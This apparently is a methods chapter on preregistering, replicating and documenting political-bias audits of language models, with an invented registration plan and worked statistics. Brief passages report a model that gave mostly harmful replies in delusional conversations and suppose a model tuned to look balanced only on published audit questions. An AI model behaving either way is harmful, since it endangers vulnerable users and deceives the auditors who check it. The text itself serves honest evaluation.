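Another three articles claimed a preregistration that the coders couldn't find. Of the 46 articles whose preregistration they did find, 25 discussed deviations from the plan, in the article or elsewhere. The other 21 didn't mention any, perhaps because there were none.

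Kruijt and colleagues preregistered their own study, which shows both the value and the limits of preregistration. They had planned to compare articles with their journals' official transparency scores, but they dropped the question and told readers why. Of the 20 journals, 11 had no score, and the scores were no longer being updated. They had also registered a minimum for agreement between coders, 0.60 on a statistic called standardized Lotus. Every practice in the table passed, but a threshold set in advance can still be too lenient. For materials, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.59, which most content analysts would reject. The team attributes this to a lopsided distribution, though the published shares for materials are fairly spread out. The 60.1% for materials is therefore the least reliable figure in the table.

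### Registered reports

Researchers can preregister a plan without anyone's approval, but in a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then collect the data and submit the full article, which the reviewers check against the plan.

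The promise removes the incentive to find something striking, since the journal can't reject the study for dull results. Reviewers can also object while the design can still be changed. Anthropic complained about the Post's test conditions only after the audit was done, and an early reviewer might well have questioned the 30-word limit.

The drawback for audits is that a company may replace its model while reviewers are still reading the plan. A newsroom can get some of the benefit faster by showing the plan to a likely critic, giving them a week to object, and publishing the objections with the results.

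### What does the plan for a content analysis contain?

The preregistration template by Conry-Murray and colleagues is for any study in which people sort open-ended material into categories. To prevent the kappa inflation described earlier, researchers using the template register when the coders will stop practicing, such as after agreement exceeds 90% twice in a row or on a fixed date. They also register the agreement threshold and whether one expert's codes will serve as the standard.

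The team's sample write-up shows what a final report should tell readers. Three assistants coded 20% of the interviews, and the researchers compared each assistant's coding with an expert's. Two assistants reached kappas of 0.76 and 0.81, above the registered minimum of 0.70, and then coded the rest. The sample omits the third assistant's kappa, although the team tells researchers in the article to report every one.

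An audit's registration should also include the model details listed in Vaccaro's template: the exact version identifier, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for retries and refusals, and, if a model does the grading, its version and prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding which comparisons will share a limit on false positives. For a small audit, it is easiest to name one main comparison and treat the rest as secondary.

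### A filled-in registration

Here is an invented plan for auditing two small models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. It uses the "coverage" variable from the codebook's wealth tax entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The two models differ in how often they give reasons for only one side of an American policy question. The auditor predicts no direction. |
| Models | openai/gpt-6-luna and anthropic/claude-haiku-5.5, through the OpenRouter API, at default temperature, with reasoning and search off. If either becomes unavailable before the last run, the auditor discards its answers and starts again with the successor that the company names. |
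| Questions | 30, drawn at random from an attached list of 240 poll questions. On each, at least 30% of Democrats take the left-leaning side and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. The seed for the draw is the first national lottery result published after registration. |
| Prompts | The poll's exact wording, with no system prompt and no word limit. Attached in full. |
| Runs | Three per question and model, on three different days of the same week, making 180 answers. |
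| Pilot | Ten questions that are not on the list, sent to both models in four formats (80 answers). The auditor kept the format with the fewest blank answers. No pilot answers enter the results. |
| Codebook | Version 1.0, attached. The unit is the whole answer. The categories are "one side only", "other side rebutted", "both sides" and "no reasons given". |
| Coders and training | Two people who disagree with each other on most of the listed issues. They don't see the models' names. They practise on pilot answers until they agree on at least 90% of two batches of 20 in a row. If they run out of pilot answers first, the auditor collects more from the pilot questions. |
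| Agreement | Both code all 180 answers separately. The target is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. |
| If they miss it | From 0.667 to 0.80, the auditor calls the result tentative. Below 0.667, the auditor revises the codebook, two new coders recode everything, and the auditor publishes both alphas. If the second is also below 0.667, the auditor makes no claim. Nobody compares the models until this step is over. |
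| Disputed codes | A computer picks one of the two codes at random. |
| Exclusions | The script resends a blank or cut-off answer once, then records it as missing. Refusals stay in as "no reasons given". A question counts only if both models have a usable answer to it. If over 10% of either model's answers are missing, the auditor reports no comparison. |
| Main analysis | For each question, one model's share of "one side only" answers minus the other's. The auditor reports the average difference with a 95% interval, treating the questions as the data, and says that the models differ only if the interval excludes zero. |
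| Secondary analyses | The same comparison with each coder's codes alone, with rebutted answers counted as one-sided, and with a 40% threshold for questions. The auditor labels anything else exploratory. |
| Deviations | A public table gives each change, its date, the reason, and whether the auditor had seen any results. Where possible, the auditor also reports the result under the original plan. |

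Registries also ask for a reason for the sample size. Suppose the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across questions. With 30 questions, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 21 points, and will usually miss one of 5 points. An auditor who works this out beforehand may decide to ask more questions, and is less likely to mistake "no significant difference" for evidence that the models are alike.

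### Where does piloting end?

In this plan, the pilot ends when the auditor submits the registration. Until then, they can change anything. Afterwards, they send the 30 questions for the first time and include every answer in the data.

A pilot can still bias the result. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one. This isn't misconduct, since prompts need refining, but the researcher may have kept the version that produced the expected pattern. Vaccaro therefore wants the registration to state how many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the claim. The invented plan also records that the final prompt was chosen because it produced the fewest blanks, a reason unrelated to politics.

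Taking the random seed from a lottery draw held after registration prevents the auditor from trying several seeds and keeping the one that selects the most convenient questions.

If the auditor can't settle everything before the pilot, they can register in stages and state what they will do for each possible outcome. For example, they could register that they will double the length limit if more than 5% of pilot answers hit it.

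Companies could also read a public plan and adjust their models to the listed questions. Registries therefore let researchers time-stamp a plan but keep it private for a time. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a non-political study of language models, registered its plan under an embargo until July 2027 but made the plan public when the paper was published.

### Have any political audits been preregistered?

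A few audits have been at least partly registered. Timoneda, as described earlier, registered targets for each topic. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller example. It tested whether models shift towards the politics implied by a question, using ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The study varied the wording ("undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants"), the assumptions built into the question, and a short biography of the user.

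Before collecting data they registered four predictions, six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), five runs, a significance test, and a rule to rerun refusals before excluding them. They planned 272,550 responses. By the end a good deal had changed:

- Developers had released newer versions of several of the models. The team eventually tested twelve: seven in the main analysis, two older ones for comparison, and three closed models that were not in the plan.
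- The number of user biographies grew from about 350 to 2,700.
- The set of survey questions that went with the biographies grew from a provisional 18 to 116.

The team lists these changes in an appendix and says that none departs from the design. That seems a little generous, because the plan allowed for extra models if "relevant ones" were released but left the team to decide which were relevant. That discretion hardly matters in this case, because loaded wording and loaded assumptions moved all ten models in the main results in the predicted direction.

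The registration was most useful where the predictions failed. The team had predicted stronger effects in free text than in multiple choice. This was true of loaded assumptions for eight of the ten models, but loaded wording had a stronger effect in multiple choice for nine of them. The team had also predicted that models would adapt to a user's demographics, but race, gender, age and education mattered little, while a stated ideology mattered a lot. Without a registration, the researchers could easily have written the paper as if they had expected these results. Because they registered the plan, readers know that its original sample-size calculation did not include the ideology label, and can treat the ideology finding with slightly more caution.

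Readers can't yet check the plan themselves, because the team has promised a link only once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until then, they have to rely on the team's summary.

### Plans can be vague

A plan that says "we will exclude low-quality answers" allows almost any exclusion. Even careful researchers leave gaps. The August 2026 registration for the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) didn't specify how the researchers would turn survey items into yes-or-no outcomes. The paper discloses its deviations about as fully as a reader can ask. It lists this one among six and labels unplanned analyses "post hoc". The researchers also switched to a larger control group, but they report the registered comparison next to the new one.

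*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* set a harsher rule, under which any recorded deviation made every claim in that part of the study "descriptive only". It applied the rule when a deviation occurred. Such a rule discourages deviations, but it also gives researchers a reason not to record small ones. Reporting the result both with and without the deviation seems better for most audits.

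Auditors can test the plan for vagueness by asking someone outside the project to carry it out. Each question that person has to ask points to a detail missing from the plan.

### Pilots are cheap enough to run in secret

The most serious objection to preregistration is that an auditor can run several versions of a 30-question audit, then register the one they like on the same day. A survey of a thousand people costs too much to run ten times. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, concluded that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

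Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers try, something else has to. Vaccaro also points out that researchers who combine existing studies can re-analyse them endlessly for free, and that their field widely endorses registration for this reason. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only the version the auditor reported. But the proposed remedy, disclosing the pilots, still relies on honesty. Registration forces a dishonest auditor to lie explicitly, which probably deters some people but not others.

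*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on trust. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't try it out on that model before registering.

They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories, when the later day was lower about half the time. The team ran 11 set-ups on 20 models and looked for false findings. In 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second, the false finding disappeared with the next model. They also registered the experiment in March 2026, and the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days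 later. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding with the previous model, and only one of them did so with Grok.

The food-diary result is weaker than it looks. The team counted a false finding whenever a model chose the later day at least 53 times out of 100, and coin flips would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Many of these findings may have been luck, and testing the same model on new diaries would have shown this just as well as testing a new model.

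A bigger problem for audits is that the model is the thing being measured, and the next model may really have different politics. In both tasks the model is only a measuring instrument, so replacing it leaves the question unchanged. The method does suit a model grader, or a general claim such as "new models from these four companies give one-sided answers to most of these questions". For a claim about one existing model, drawing new questions after registration is a better safeguard, though an auditor could still secretly test the whole list first.

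### Models change before the study starts

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran into this problem, and any slow audit will. Registering a rule for choosing the model works better than registering only a model's name. Thomas and colleagues advise making the rule precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. Their rule included general-purpose chat models from four companies, listed on OpenRouter, and excluded any labelled "mini", "lite", "nano" or "small". It also specified what to do if a model kept giving unusable answers. The wait for an eligible release needn't be long. Someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average.

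### Exploration has value

Some of the most useful ideas about audits came from unplanned exploration. For example, nobody would have registered a prediction about the word "essay" in the Post's prompt before the critic noticed by chance that it might have an effect.

Registration still allows unplanned analysis, as long as the auditor labels the findings as exploratory. To test the critic's guess that removing the word "essay" lowers the one-sided share, another auditor could register that single claim and check it on new questions, which would take little work.

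### Reporting every reasonable choice

Registration stops an auditor from choosing a design after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the design good. If the Post had registered its audit and followed the plan exactly, it would still have reported 80% for GPT-5.5, and that figure would still have depended on the 30-word limit.

An auditor can instead run all the defensible versions and publish every result, which is called a multiverse analysis. Vaccaro suggests registering the full list of versions and a rule for summarising them.

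Testing every combination of these choices is quite feasible for the small audit at the start of this section. Only the length limit and the system prompt require new answers, so the auditor needs four sets of 30 answers, or 120 answers, for each model. The exclusion and scoring rules reuse those answers, although someone has to code them for both coverage and overall lean. Testing every combination also separates the effects of the choices, which the critic's step-by-step replication couldn't do.

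Suppose the auditor compares two models in this way. If Model A is more one-sided in all 24 versions, by anything from 4 to 31 points, the auditor can defend the ranking but not any single figure for the gap. If A is more one-sided in the 12 versions with a word limit and less so in the 12 without one, the ranking depends on the word limit, and the auditor has to mention that in the headline. The 24 results aren't independent, though, because each set of answers produces six of them, and an unlucky set would distort all six.

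The auditor still has to decide which versions of the analysis are reasonable. Someone who wants a model to look biased could add five more scoring rules that all favor that result and report that "most analyses" found bias. Registering the list in advance helps only if the list is fair, so it's worth asking someone who expects the opposite result to add versions before any answers are collected. The auditor should also name the main version before then. Otherwise, they could choose the headline result after seeing all 24.

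## What does another team need to repeat the audit?

A registered plan lets readers check whether an auditor did what they promised. Checking the result requires another team to repeat some of the work. That team can do so only if the auditor kept good records and, for some checks, if the model still exists.

### Three kinds of repeat

| Repeat | What the other team needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
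| Recode the stored answers | Every raw answer, the codebook, each coder's codes and the analysis code | Whether the published figures follow from those answers |
| Rerun the same prompts on the same model | The exact prompts and settings, and access to the model | Whether the model gives similar answers on another day |
| Test the claim with new prompts or a newer model | A precise claim and the rule for choosing questions | Whether the finding holds beyond the original audit |

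Recoding is a reproduction and the other two are replications, but some researchers use these words differently. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) uses "replicability" for repeating an analysis with the same data and model, and "reproducibility" for applying the same model to new data. A team should therefore say exactly what it repeated.

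Recoding requires no access to the model, so anyone can still do it years later. The Post's critic began by having a newer model relabel the 180 published answers. But even redoing the calculations can go wrong. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the original code matched the figures to two decimal places 76.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for teams with only a written description.

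A rerun can show whether the original answers were due to chance, but the team has to do it before the company changes or withdraws the model.

A failed replication is hardest to interpret when the team has tested the claim under new conditions. If the team changed both the questions and the model, it can't tell which change caused the failure. It should also run the old questions on the new model and, if possible, the new questions on the old one.

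### The record to keep

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to provide everything needed for a rerun. Only five of those could be rerun, and none of their results were fully reproduced. In one, GPT-4 had reportedly translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but 15 reruns gave about 46–55%. The original paper didn't specify the version of GPT-4, so the reruns may have tested a different one.

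A political audit is usually simpler than these studies, but it can fail in the same ways. The auditor should keep:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts and any system prompt | The critic could test the effect of the Post's word limit only because the Post had printed it. |
| Full model identifier, provider, and the date and time of each run | "ChatGPT" can refer to many different models. |
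| Settings, such as temperature, reasoning and length limit | They can change the answers. If the service doesn't let the auditor choose one, the record should say so. |
| App or API, and whether search and memory were on | Nobody can reconstruct the search results or remembered conversations later. |
| Every raw answer, including refusals, blanks and error messages | Another team may want to count them differently, as with DeepSeek's blanks in the Swedish study. |
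| Every version of the codebook, and any grader's prompt | New coders need the same rules. |
| Each coder's codes from before they settled disagreements | Readers can then calculate agreement for any variable or model. |
| Code, software versions and a dated log of changes | Missing files and unspecified software versions were the commonest obstacles for Angermeir's team. |

Recent checklists cover much of this. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 items, each supported by more than two-thirds of an expert panel. Conversation transcripts didn't reach that threshold, so they are optional. That is too lenient for an audit, because the transcripts are its data. Medical researchers have a longer checklist, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues,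 2025), with 19 main items and 50 subitems.

The auditor should ask someone outside the project to recreate the main table from the files, because a checklist can't show whether the files work. Some of the papers that Angermeir's team examined had a badge certifying that their materials were reusable, but a year later about half of these no longer met the badge's requirements. After this test, the auditor should deposit a fixed copy of the files in an archive that issues a permanent identifier, because, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out, a GitHub repository can change or disappear.

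### Commercial models change and disappear

A commercial model may become unavailable even if the audit was recorded perfectly. Its name may also be a pointer that the company can redirect to a newer model at any time, so an auditor who records only that name hasn't identified the model they tested. For example, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026.

Such a model can change considerably, as Kirgis and colleagues found in their study of delusional conversations. In August 2025, "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October the ratio had reversed, under the same model name and with the same 14 opening prompts. The sample was small, but random variation is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

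A dated version is safer, but only until the company withdraws it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed another model in that study, "chatgpt-4o-latest", from its API in February 2026 after three months' notice. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, after which requests to that model fail. It lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI has also given much less notice. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that the company announced on a Monday that it would end support for its Codex model by Thursday, although about a hundred academic papers had used it.

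Anthropic acknowledges that researchers who want to compare models lose access to those it retires. It has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Until it does, outsiders can only recode a retired model's old answers or test its successor. An auditor who wants an independent rerun should therefore arrange it for the weeks after publication.

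### Twelve models, almost every day for four months

The best evidence of drift in political answers comes from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions in 22 versions each, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They sent most of these 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Four of the models could search the web.

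To separate changes in the models from changes in the news, the team included questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the campaign, such as how the election process works. Software then turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. The team compared each day's list, *u*, with the model's average list for the same prompt, *v*:

$$\text{Distance} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

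The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. A lasting jump in the distance suggests that the model or the test has changed.

The team found such jumps around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump appeared in GPT-4o when OpenAI switched the name "GPT-4o" from a May version to an August one. The other two have no known explanation. The 3 September jump affected several Claude and GPT models, including a date-stamped version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which began apologising before it declined to predict vote shares.

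Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day by coincidence. The team switched to a different Perplexity model around that date, so another possible cause is a change in the team's own software. A dated log of changes to the scripts could help confirm or rule this out.

Answers also varied from day to day at temperature zero, most noticeably for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Cen and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but the rounding differences described earlier may explain some of the variation.

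The distance measures only how much the text changed, and most of the changes the team describes were mild. The study therefore shows that answers can shift without any announcement, but not that the models' political stance drifted. Because the team released the answers, someone else could test for political drift by applying a political codebook to them.

The team also caught a false result by reading the raw answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seemed unusually stable when it had access to search, but the length limit set by the team had cut off many of its answers while it was still restating the question.

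### What can open-weight models add?

Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model, so a company can't take it away. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue that psychologists should prioritise open models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, arguing that closed models are generally unsuitable for science, with some exceptions.

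In a 2024 working paper, the political scientists Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera. The language models' labels varied more than those of crowd workers, except for the labels from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several different models against a single pool of workers. Labels from several separately recruited pools might have varied more.

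For an audit to be repeatable, downloading the model matters as much as choosing one with open weights. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open-weight models label British manifesto sentences by ideology, 100 times per sentence. When they used OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosting companies, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. On their own hardware at temperature zero, the labels were perfectly reproducible. An auditor who uses such a service should at least record which host answered each request.

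Many audits are meant to measure how ChatGPT or Claude behaves, so an open-weight model can't replace the closed one, but the auditor can add an archived open-weight model as a control. If a second team gets the same result as before for the control but a different one for ChatGPT, it has probably repeated the method faithfully, and the most likely explanation is that ChatGPT has changed. If both results differ, the team should look for a difference in method first. The auditor can also use an archived model as the grader, so that later teams can grade new answers the same way.

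### When do two results agree?

Two audits can both find that a model leans left but report very different figures. When Angermeir's team reran a study of computer-written search patterns, it found the same trends, but 21 of the 26 original figures fell outside the range of results from its reruns.

It is also a mistake to compare only statistical significance. Suppose the first audit finds that Model A gives one-sided answers 12 percentage points more often than Model B, with a standard error of 5. A second audit, with new questions, finds a gap of 7 points, also with a standard error of 5. Only the first result is significantly different from zero. But the two gaps differ by just 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is:

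$$SE_d = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2} = \sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} = 7.1$$

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +19 points, so the audits' results are compatible but too imprecise to show close agreement.

If both teams used the same questions, only run-to-run variation counts. In the critic's repeat of the Post's audit, Claude's left-only share was 5.3 points lower than in the original. Suppose that two runs of a question get different codes 9% of the time, as in the earlier example of a model run five times. The Post's main result used one run of each of its 30 questions and the critic apparently used five, so:

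$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{2}\left(\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{150}\right)} = 0.042$$

The margin of error is about 8 points, so the observed fall of 5.3 points could easily be chance.

The teams also need to decide how large a difference would matter. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend setting a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. That margin can be too strict for a stable model. In one of their tasks, Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 out of 1 in three runs. A repeat that scored 0.510 would fail, although the difference is negligible. The margin can be too lenient for an unstable model, because almost any result would pass.

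It is better to choose a margin based on what would change the audit's conclusion. With a margin of 10 points, the possible outcomes include:

| Difference, with 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +3 (−3 to +9) | The result replicated. |
| +6 (+3 to +9) | The result changed slightly, but still replicated. |
| +22 (+13 to +31) | The result did not replicate. |
| −5 (−14 to +3) | The repeat is inconclusive. |

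The last row roughly matches Claude's case, so even that apparently successful repeat is compatible with a difference of more than 10 points. More runs would narrow the interval. The same standards should apply to a company that says it couldn't replicate a finding, as OpenAI said of the Post's.

### Should the auditor publish every prompt?

Publishing every prompt lets critics find loaded questions and rerun the audit. But developers can then train later models on those prompts, either deliberately or because the published files end up in their training data. A newer model might then give balanced answers to the published questions and one-sided answers to other political questions.

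This problem already affects other tests of language models. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested GPT-4's labelling on password-protected datasets because they thought public ones had probably contaminated earlier studies. If the prompts are secret, though, readers have to trust that the auditor chose them fairly. Secret prompts also aren't completely secret, since an auditor who uses a company's API sends the company every prompt.

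Publication can't affect a model version that the developer has already finished training. The auditor therefore needs secrecy mainly for comparisons with later models, which makes a mixed solution possible:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from a defined list, then split them at random into two sets of 100.
2. Publish one set in full, with its answers and codes. For the other, publish only the overall results.
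3. Publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file.
4. Let a few critics from different political sides inspect the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement.
5. Release the secret set after a fixed period, such as two years, and draw a new one.

Because the split is random, a model should score about the same on both sets. Suppose a new model gives one-sided answers to 20% of the public questions and 50% of the secret ones. That 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is a poor explanation, and the model may have been trained on the public questions. With only 20 questions in each set, the margin would be about 28 points, almost as large as the gap itself.

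### Funding and ties to developers

An auditor should disclose who paid for the work and any relationship with a company whose model they tested, including jobs, consulting, shares, free credits and early access to models. The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues covers funding, professional affiliations and free access to computing or models. In a political audit, the auditor should also disclose work for parties, campaigns and advocacy groups, since that work could give them a stake in the result.

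Cen and colleagues give a useful example of funding disclosure. They spent $33,482 of their own budget and received research credits worth $10,000 from OpenAI and $1,300 from Google. They also asked Anthropic and Perplexity for credits but received none. They state that the companies had no influence over the design or analysis.

Credits could still affect an audit without anyone interfering, because they determine which models the auditor can afford to test and how often. The auditor should therefore disclose what the credits paid for. The auditor should also disclose whether any company saw the questions or results before publication, and whether anything was changed in response. Asking a company for comment is normal in journalism, but readers should know if its reply led the auditor to drop a question.
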